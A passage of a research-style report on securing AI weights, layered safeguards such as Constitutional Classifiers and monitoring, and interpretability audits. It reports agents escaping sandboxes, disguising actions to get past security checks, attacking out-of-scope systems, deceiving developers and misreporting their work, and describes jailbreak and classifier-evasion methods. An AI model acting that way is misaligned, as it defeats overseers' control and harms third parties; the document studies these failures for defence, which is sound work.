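Keeping weights unpublished is not the same as protecting them from theft. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues of RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels in their 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional attackers looking for easy targets
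- SL3: organised criminal groups and insiders
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state agencies
- SL5: those agencies' highest-priority operations

Attackers could use 38 distinct routes to steal model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report that its chief executive co-wrote. A developer has to guard every route that its likely attackers could use.

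The highest security level is still largely a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which is only the first revision of a detailed standard, describes it as security that could plausibly defeat attackers whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. A developer would be rash to assume that its weights are safe from a determined government.

A claim that weights are secure should therefore specify a security level. SL3 security is a reason to neglect tamper resistance against criminals, but not against a foreign intelligence agency, which could steal the weights and remove a shallow refusal as easily as anyone else. The tamper-resistance defences tested so far wouldn't stop the agency either, so the risk of theft is a better reason to improve security, or to leave hazardous knowledge out of the model, than to train for tamper resistance with current methods.

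Employees who work with the weights can also remove the safety training without stealing the weights. Security against insiders therefore has to limit what they can do with a model, as well as stop them from copying it.

### How long secrecy protects an ability

Even perfect security can't stop another developer from publishing a model that is just as capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate how long this takes. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better than it. On average, that date was four months earlier.

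This method favors open models. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old when Kimi K2.6 was released, scored 153.5.

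The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was the strongest open model at the time of testing.

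| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, main method | General | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, stricter method | General | 6 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 on short tasks | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 on simulated attacks | Hacking | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, open models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |

AISI finds that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed, while Epoch AI finds that it has grown slightly from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies don't always release their best models.

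If $L$ is the lag and $T_{\text{theft}}$ is the time until somebody steals the closed model, secrecy keeps an ability away from people who would use it without safeguards for about

$$T_{\text{protected}}=\min(T_{\text{theft}},L)$$

Suppose a comparable open model arrives four months after a closed one, and thieves would need two years to steal the closed model's weights. Securing the weights for five years would then add no protection, because the open model would arrive long before the thieves succeeded. If they would need only one month, better security could add up to three months of protection. This calculation leaves out the benefit of denying thieves the newest model, which is months ahead of anything they could download.

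These months help most if likely victims use them to prepare. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. If software companies need nine months to fix the weaknesses a new model can find, a four-month lag leaves them exposed for five months, and a seven-month lag leaves them exposed for two.

The lag may be longer for the most dangerous abilities. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. A lag of four to seven months would put open equivalents between August and November. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a later open model, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in joint British and American tests. Kimi K3 helped with offensive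 hacking without refusing.

The lag depends partly on how well companies keep their methods secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of it. A company could therefore lose its lead even if its weights were never stolen.

A short lag between closed and open models weakens the case for relying on secrecy, but it doesn't strengthen the case for deeper safety training in closed models, because someone who can download an equally capable model has no need to attack the closed one. Work that protects open models, such as data filtering, would help, as would faster preparation by likely victims. Refusals in current open models offer little protection even before anyone edits the weights. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got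 past the refusals by trying again a few times.

### Misbehaviour without an attacker

Securing a model against outsiders doesn't help when the model causes trouble during ordinary work for its own developer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods, which the company had made available for limited internal use. In one task, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and report its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Under the public project's instructions, participants submit results to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then submitted its results there.

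In another task, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing and openly explained that it was trying to get around the check. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole tasks instead of single actions. It then restored limited use and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

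Token depth doesn't explain these failures, because there was no harmful request to refuse and nobody had written part of the model's reply. OpenAI points to the model's persistence, tests that had missed the behaviour, and the model's poor memory for instructions during long tasks. Training it to remember instructions better kept it aligned for longer, so the failures were partly due to limited ability.

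Forgetfulness can't explain why the model disguised its actions to get past a check it had recognised. Instead, whatever it had learned about respecting limits seems not to have generalised to a case where a limit blocked its goal. Earlier models had given up on the GitHub submission because they were less persistent and couldn't find a way out, so their better behaviour was weak evidence that training had taught them to respect restrictions.

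In a more serious case that came to light the same month, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to complete a cybersecurity test, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. The two tests put the models in different situations,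 so both results can be right. A perfect score on a test modelled on one known failure gives limited assurance about other failures.

### When the developer's own training makes a model less safe

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch after internal tests. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. Nobody had stolen or attacked the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. Mint reports that the new model had improved on laziness.

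Training for persistence may have weakened restraint that earlier training had established. This would be a failure of durability, but only if OpenAI had started from the finished GPT-6 Astra and not from a base model. Alternatively, the new training may have rewarded pressing on more than asking first. In that case, the stronger incentive could have outweighed even deep safety training.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. This plan fits the second explanation slightly better, though it would be sensible under either. Further training doesn't always make a model less safe. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* reports alignment improvements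 that persist under pressure.

The case also shows an advantage of closed deployment. OpenAI could test the model and decide not to release it. If it had found the problem after release, it could have withdrawn access, which the publisher of an open model cannot do.

Weight security may depend on how models behave, because agents now work inside the companies that hold the weights. When OpenAI replayed earlier tasks with its new safeguards, the long-running model still explored other machines without good reason and tried but failed to reach some belonging to other employees. OpenAI rated the incident as low severity.

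On September 20, a different agent reached a public chatbot during training, although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. Mint reports that a monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. An agent with more harmful aims could use the same persistence to attack the systems that protect the weights.

### Which kinds of depth can wait

Closed deployment makes two kinds of depth less urgent: resistance to malicious retraining, and refusal that is spread across many components. Both matter mainly when an attacker can change the weights. But a developer still needs them if some attackers could get past its security, or if it plans to publish the weights later.

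Token depth still has some value when the weights are closed and secured. A service can stop users from writing the start of a reply, and software outside the model can check the reply as the model writes it. But an attacker can still send an optimised suffix or sample many replies without access to the weights. Recovery training made both attacks much less successful against Llama-2 with little loss of usefulness, so developers of closed models have little reason to skip it.

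Developers also need safety to last through their own later training and customers' harmless fine-tuning. A developer can choose the data, compare each new version with the last and discard any that has become less safe. But this works only if the developer's tests detect the change, and OpenAI's existing tests had missed the long-running model's failures.

Closed weights don't help safety training generalise. The purchasing agent that withholds a safety report would do the same on perfectly secure servers, and a model that works alone for days will encounter more situations its developers never considered. Closed weights may even make these failures harder to study, since some kinds of safety research require access to the weights, as AISI notes.

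## Building safeguards around a shallow model

Because a model's trained dispositions will sometimes fail, a developer can try to make the whole service safe with system-level safeguards that don't depend on them. These include classifiers that stop dangerous exchanges and checks on who may use the model. In Anthropic's tests, classifiers blocked far more attempts to get weapons information than refusal training did. But a single attack can defeat several safeguards at once, and most safeguards are designed to detect misuse by people, not bad decisions by the model.

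### Four layers

Suppose somebody asks a chat service for help with a chemical weapon, and clever wording gets past the model's refusal training. The company still has four ways to prevent harm:

1. Classifiers read the request and the reply, and stop the exchange if it looks dangerous.
2. Identity and access checks limit who can use the model's most dangerous abilities.
3. Usage monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, such as an account that keeps triggering the classifiers.
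4. Rapid repair closes a gap after someone finds it, for every user at once.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, in which the service no longer depends on refusal training alone. The company combines the model's own refusals with classifiers and later analysis of suspicious use, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, and runs a round-the-clock response programme.

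### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented classifiers of this kind come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. They call these rules a constitution, though it is separate from the document that describes Claude's character. A language model without safety training wrote examples of requests and replies to allow and to block. Software then translated and paraphrased these examples and disguised them with known jailbreaks, and the team trained two classifiers on the results.

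The input classifier reads the user's prompt. At every token of the reply, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the service stops the reply once this score passes a threshold. How many tokens deep the model's safety training reaches therefore matters less, because the output classifier keeps checking the reply after its opening words.

Sharma and colleagues aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most dangerous questions in a subject. A novice building a weapon would need reliable answers about many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues took the 60% from their most successful tester. Real steps aren't independent, and an attacker with some training could fill in gaps.

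To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They submitted 113 reports, but none described an attack that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The most successful attacks mostly exploited the grading, for example by drawing out very long answers that happened to cover many points on the marking scheme.

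However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so no company could have sold it. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 3,000 hours of human red teaming tested the prototype, not the improved classifiers, so the red-teaming results and the low refusal rate come from different systems.

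The team also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of the testers' prompts.

| Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because testers had often reworded their questions so heavily that even an unprotected model gave little harmful detail. Still, the classifiers stopped far more jailbreaks than safety training did. In a separate automated test with unfamiliar jailbreaks, the model blocked 14% of attempts without the classifiers and 95% with them.

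### A cheaper successor

Attackers later found that they could exploit the 2025 design by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by having the model answer in coded language that looked innocent when read without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request.

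This took more compute, so they added a lightweight first check that sends only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a simple classifier of the kind used in Any-Depth Alignment. It needs almost no extra compute because it reads internal states that the model has already computed. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

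| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

A serious jailbreak here is one that answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The reduction in compute is large and convincing. The gain in robustness is less certain, because finding a single serious jailbreak is consistent with a true rate as high as the older design's. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement must come from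 something other than the new architecture.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of red teaming. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues described an automated attack whose only feedback is whether the service blocked each attempt (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*). AISI, where some of the team work, believes it was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that a well-resourced attacker could evade the classifiers on three Claude models newer than Opus 4 with little loss of the model's ability. Defenders had some reason to hope for a larger loss, because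 two disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%.

Classifiers are still useful despite these failures. AISI has broken the safeguards of every model it has tested, but it reports that some now take more time and expertise to break. Like tamper resistance, classifiers protect a model by making attacks harder.

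### One model with two levels of safeguards

Access checks let a company set different limits for different users. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Some biology limits are looser in Mythos 5.1 for approved life scientists, and Anthropic planned to loosen limits for approved cybersecurity workers too. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first.

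When a Fable 5.1 user asks for help with hacking, a probe screens the exchange and a second model helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, the service passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Fable 5.1 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, even though the underlying model is Anthropic's strongest at hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company had used the same arrangement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

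Tiered access gives different users different abilities, as removable knowledge modules would, but it leaves all the knowledge in the weights. Its safety therefore depends entirely on classifiers detecting dangerous requests and vetting identifying trustworthy users.

Deciding which security work to block is difficult because defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for security flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but blocks the same work on compiled programs, where attackers more often need it. The classifiers still stop some legitimate work, and they block more defensive coding than Claude Opus 5's classifiers do.

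An outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and never obtained a complete working exploit from it alone. But in ten sessions, the testers split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, without showing the model their target. Four of these sessions produced an exploit after a weaker model supplied the decisive steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable's help, which would make this a minor failure. Still, the method shows why safeguards need to do more than judge each exchange separately.

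The release also shows how much a developer can come to rely on the outer layers. With no system prompt, the shared model answered 94.7% of harmful test requests safely, compared with 96.3% for Opus 5. The instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app raised the figure to 99.5%.

### Monitoring and repair

Usage monitoring limits how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose 0.1% of attempts get past the other layers. Someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes the account after 20, the chance falls to 2%. Monitoring works particularly well against automated attacks that adjust after each block, because they have to trigger many blocks before they succeed. Attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts, so monitoring works better when the company also checks who is opening them.

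Monitoring can also connect requests that look harmless on their own. OpenAI says it improved how its safeguards for Astra use context from other conversations, and expanded its monitoring of high-risk users. A patient attacker might still split the work across services run by different companies, so that no company would see the whole task.

Repairing a failure depends on someone noticing and reporting it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. The center's experts first thought other protections made the flaws harmless, but when they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, it worked about half the time. Government testers reported flaws like these to OpenAI so that it could fix them, which a criminal who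 found the same combination would not have done.

### When layers fail together

The case for using several layers often rests on simple multiplication. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their mistakes are independent, the share that gets past all three is

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.001,$$

or 0.1%. But some attacks may defeat every layer for the same reason. Let $c$ be the share of attempts that do, and let $m$ be each layer's miss rate on the rest. The total is then

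$$c+(1-c)\,m^3$$

With $c=0.05$ and $m=0.1$, about 5.1% of attempts succeed, roughly fifty times the rate from the first calculation. Halving every layer's miss rate would only lower the total to about 5.0%, while reducing $c$ to 0.01 would lower it to 1.1%. A developer in this position should look for the shared weakness before improving the separate layers.

Classifiers trained on the same examples probably share some blind spots. Cunningham and colleagues found that two conventional classifiers ranked jailbreak attempts more similarly than a conventional classifier and a probe did. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. Software errors can also create shared weaknesses. During the 2025 red teaming, a bug let users receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply.

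The 5% is also unlikely to stay fixed. An attacker who finds a method that defeats every layer will keep using it and may share it. Developers can avoid part of the problem by testing layers in sequence, as Sharma and colleagues did. Their output classifier let through about a quarter of the attacks that had already passed the input classifier, and that figure reflects any weaknesses shared by the two classifiers that their testers had found.

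Better refusal training still helps under this approach because it leaves fewer requests for the outer layers to catch. On OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share left for the outer layers fell from 41% to 8.5%.

### The model beneath the layers

Evaluators switch off a model's outer safeguards to find out what it would do if they failed. AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in a simulation where an agent was supposed to work only on certain targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs with its cyber classifiers off. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute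 accurate security reviews.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

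These results describe the model rather than the public service, where OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Still, the results show how many attacks the safeguards may have to block. If the safeguards stopped nine in ten, nearly 3% of runs under the same conditions would still end in an attack.

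Switching off safeguards can be dangerous. In another set of cyber tests, AISI wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do, so it turned off the developers' classifiers and gave agents access to the internet. The agents took what AISI describes as sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

As models become more capable, each failure of the outer layers can do more damage. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The network had no security staff responding to the attack, and a configuration error gave the models a head start, so the results don't prove that they could defeat a real company's defenses.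 Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as listing safeguards and monitoring among the barriers to criminals using this ability. If a model can do ten times as much harm, its safeguards have to fail a tenth as often to keep the expected harm the same.

### Where the layers don't reach

All these protections depend on the developer running the model, so they don't cover downloaded weights, and they protect a closed model only while its weights stay secure.

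Even on a closed service, a classifier for misuse may not catch an agent's own bad decisions. For Astra, OpenAI added separate classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task. The company says these can't replace good alignment, and hopes that future models will never trigger them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's behaviour is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A model may also interfere with its safeguards. Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task.

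Monitors can miss a bad decision that looks like ordinary work. For example, an AI purchasing agent that withholds a safety report may receive a legitimate request, use only permitted tools, and write a summary with nothing dangerous in it. To catch the omission, a monitor would have to know that the report exists and that somebody should have seen it. The company could require the agent to forward every such report to a person, but only if someone had anticipated the problem, which the people who designed its safety training did not.

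## Using interpretability to check whether values survive further training

Monitoring software can miss a bad decision that looks like ordinary work, so some researchers want to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. After each round of training, a developer could check whether the internal causes of good behaviour are still there. Current methods can often detect that training has changed a model, and sometimes reveal what it learned. They can't rule out a harmful goal, and the best of them find hidden behaviours about as often as well-designed questioning that doesn't look inside the model.

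### What a check has to show

Suppose an AI purchasing agent discloses every safety report in its developer's tests, and still does so after the developer trains it on new data. The process that led it to disclose the reports may have survived, or the new data may have taught it a routine that gives the same answers on these tests but different ones elsewhere. The test results fit both explanations, so the developer has to check whether the same internal state still causes the behaviour.

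Claims about such checks vary in strength:

- Detection: training changed something that matters inside the model.
- Identification: the change has a known content, such as a new habit of hiding bad news from customers.
- Certification: the model has no harmful goal.

All training changes the weights, so detecting changes is only useful if we can tell important ones from routine ones. Certifying a model's goals is much harder than identifying some of them, because certification requires ruling out goals that nobody thought to look for.

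### Probes and persona vectors

A probe, like the ones in Any-Depth Alignment and Anthropic's newer classifiers, estimates from a model's internal state whether some property is present. If $h$ is the internal state, a linear probe computes

$$p=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, so $p$ lies between 0 and 1. Developers fit $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples, then keep them fixed and apply the probe to the model after further training.

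Further training can make a probe's results misleading. It may rotate the direction that represents the property, so the old probe no longer measures it correctly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can also fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. But probes can still work after rotation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reviews evidence that tools built on a base model often, though not always, work on its chat version.

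A probe can also keep working after the behaviour has gone. Zhang and colleagues' classifier, for example, still caught most harmful replies after harmful fine-tuning. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which fine-tuning suppresses behaviour quickly but changes internal representations slowly. A good probe score is therefore weak evidence that a value still governs the model's behaviour.

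Persona vectors are directions for character traits such as dishonesty. Researchers find one much as Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction, by comparing a model's average internal states when it shows the trait and when it suppresses it. If $\hat v$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the shift along it after training is

$$s=\hat v^{\top}(\bar h_{\text{after}}-\bar h_{\text{before}})$$

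where $\bar h$ is the average state on a fixed set of prompts. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews experiments in which such vectors predicted the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced. Adding the vector for misalignment caused misaligned behaviour, and subtracting it suppressed the behaviour. Developers can also screen data before they use it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), measuring how far each training example moves along a persona direction can flag examples that ordinary content filters miss.

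However, a direction can persist through further training even if the model's values change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors extracted early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The directions had survived every stage of post-training, even though post-training changed how strongly the model expressed the corresponding traits. A model can use the same representation of dishonesty to avoid a lie or to write one, so the developer has to measure how strongly the direction is active and how behaviour changes when it is removed.

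### Comparing a model before and after training

Probes and persona vectors only find changes that somebody chose to look for. Model diffing compares two versions of a model and searches for whatever is different. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran each pair of models on the same 10,000 passages of unrelated text. They took the internal states at a middle layer for each of the first five tokens and averaged the differences:

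$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $i$ is the passage, $j$ the token position and $N$ the number of passages. They then translated each average difference into related words, and added an enlarged copy of it to the model's states as the model wrote. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke with a baking manual.

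An agent based on GPT-5 read these results, asked both versions of the model up to five questions, and guessed what the training had been about. It identified at least the broad subject for 91% of 33 test models. An agent that could ask fifty questions but had no information about the model's internals did so for 39%. The first agent correctly described the training in detail for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

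This advantage depends on unusually narrow training. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents' answers were on average no better than one that named only the broad subject. Broad chat training left few or no traces. Other methods are designed to detect subtler changes. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of internal features for both versions of the model and shows which features belong to only one of them. But *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two errors that can make a shared concept look new.

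Comparing the models' answers may work as well as examining their internals. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that a language model comparing outputs performed about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, which break internal states into features that people can often name. *Diff Mining* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, comparing the probabilities that the two versions give to possible next tokens. These probabilities may shift before the text visibly changes.

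### Activation Oracles

An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states, which researchers call activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used about a million training examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting nearby words. To examine a new model, they record its states as it processes a prompt and insert them into the oracle's own processing. If $h_i$ is the oracle's state at a placeholder token and $v_i$ is a recorded state, the software replaces $h_i$ with

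$$h_i'=h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The fraction keeps the direction of the recorded state and discards its magnitude, so the oracle can read states of different magnitudes. An auditor can then ask the oracle a question in plain English, such as "What is the model's goal?"

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on models trained to keep secrets. When a model had learned to hint at a word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For models that followed hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 H100 hours.

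The oracle also interpreted the difference between a model's states before and after training on bad advice. It averaged 2 out of 5, about the same as Minder and colleagues' method. A score of 2 means the auditor could tell that the training was about a subject such as risky finance, but not that something was wrong with the model. Since most of these models behaved normally outside the subject they were trained on, a higher score may not have been possible.

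Activation Oracles often guess wrong and rarely express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the internal state and base its answer on that text. The auditor would then learn only what they could have learned by reading the conversation.

### Introspection Adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to describe behaviours that they had picked up in fine-tuning. They made many copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each with a known behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained one adapter, a small set of extra LoRA weights, to make every copy describe its own behaviour when asked. For copy $i$, with its own fine-tuning changes $\Delta_i$ to the original model $M$, the adapter $A$ minimises

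$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M\oplus\Delta_i\oplus A}(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $\oplus$ means adding weights, $x$ is a question about the model's behaviour and $y$ is the correct description. A second stage of training favours accurate reports over invented ones. Afterwards, a developer can attach the adapter to any new model fine-tuned from the same original.

Shenoy and colleagues tried the adapter on nine models that answered encrypted requests for harmful help but behaved normally in plain text. The adapter's reports led to the right conclusion in 57.8% of trials, and at least once for seven of the nine models. None of the adapter's training examples involved encryption.

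Building an adapter requires hundreds of specially trained models, but applying it takes little compute, which suits a developer that has to check many fine-tuned versions. The adapter is better at finding new behaviours than old ones. It described a behaviour in 22% to 26% of answers when fine-tuning had added it, but in 8% to 10% when the original model already had it. Shenoy and colleagues did not train the adapter to notice that a value had disappeared.

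False reports are a serious problem. With the adapter, models that did not deliberately underperform still reported doing so in 15.8% of answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) objects more generally that a model's self-description comes from the same parameters that may have changed. Shenoy and colleagues' results show that self-reports can still be useful if developers treat them as leads to investigate.

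### Looking inside compared with asking questions

An alignment audit checks a trained model for hidden or unintended goals and behaviours. In a 2025 experiment led by Anthropic, human teams audited a model that had learned to exploit flaws in reward models (the programs that score replies during training) and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. The result shows that such audits can work, but the number of successful teams is weak evidence of how much interpretability contributed.

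Later tools have had mixed success on versions of this model. With an Introspection Adapter, its answers disclosed 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter, but never the objective behind them.

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models, to compare auditing tools. They planted each of 14 behaviours by two methods and used two ways of training the models not to confess. One model secretly favours Russia's interests, and another praises only Anthropic's researchers. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model and makes ten guesses about its planted behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is right.

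The next table combines Sheshadri and colleagues' results with those of Shenoy and colleagues, who ran the same test for their adapter.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Pushing internal states towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Best earlier internal method | 44% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Automated writing of user messages | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
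| Introspection Adapter | 59% |

The automated tools work without access to the model's internals. A second language model writes many varied prompts and collects the replies, for example by having the audited model continue a plain text or write the user's side of a conversation. Shenoy and colleagues report a lead of six percentage points over the next-best method, but the lead shrinks to one point using Sheshadri and colleagues' figure for text completion.

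Results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. For models trained on documents about their behaviour and given the weaker training against confession, internal methods raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confession, these methods did slightly worse than chat alone. For the hardest group, trained on example conversations, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

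Good internal evidence doesn't always help an auditing agent. For a model that cheated on coding tests, sparse autoencoders pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. On a model that opposed AI regulation, the same tools raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, although automated prefilling reached 15. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that tools such as Activation Oracles give auditing agents no clear advantage so far.

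These success rates are far too low for certification. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that training has left a harmful behaviour. If an audit would find it 59% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to

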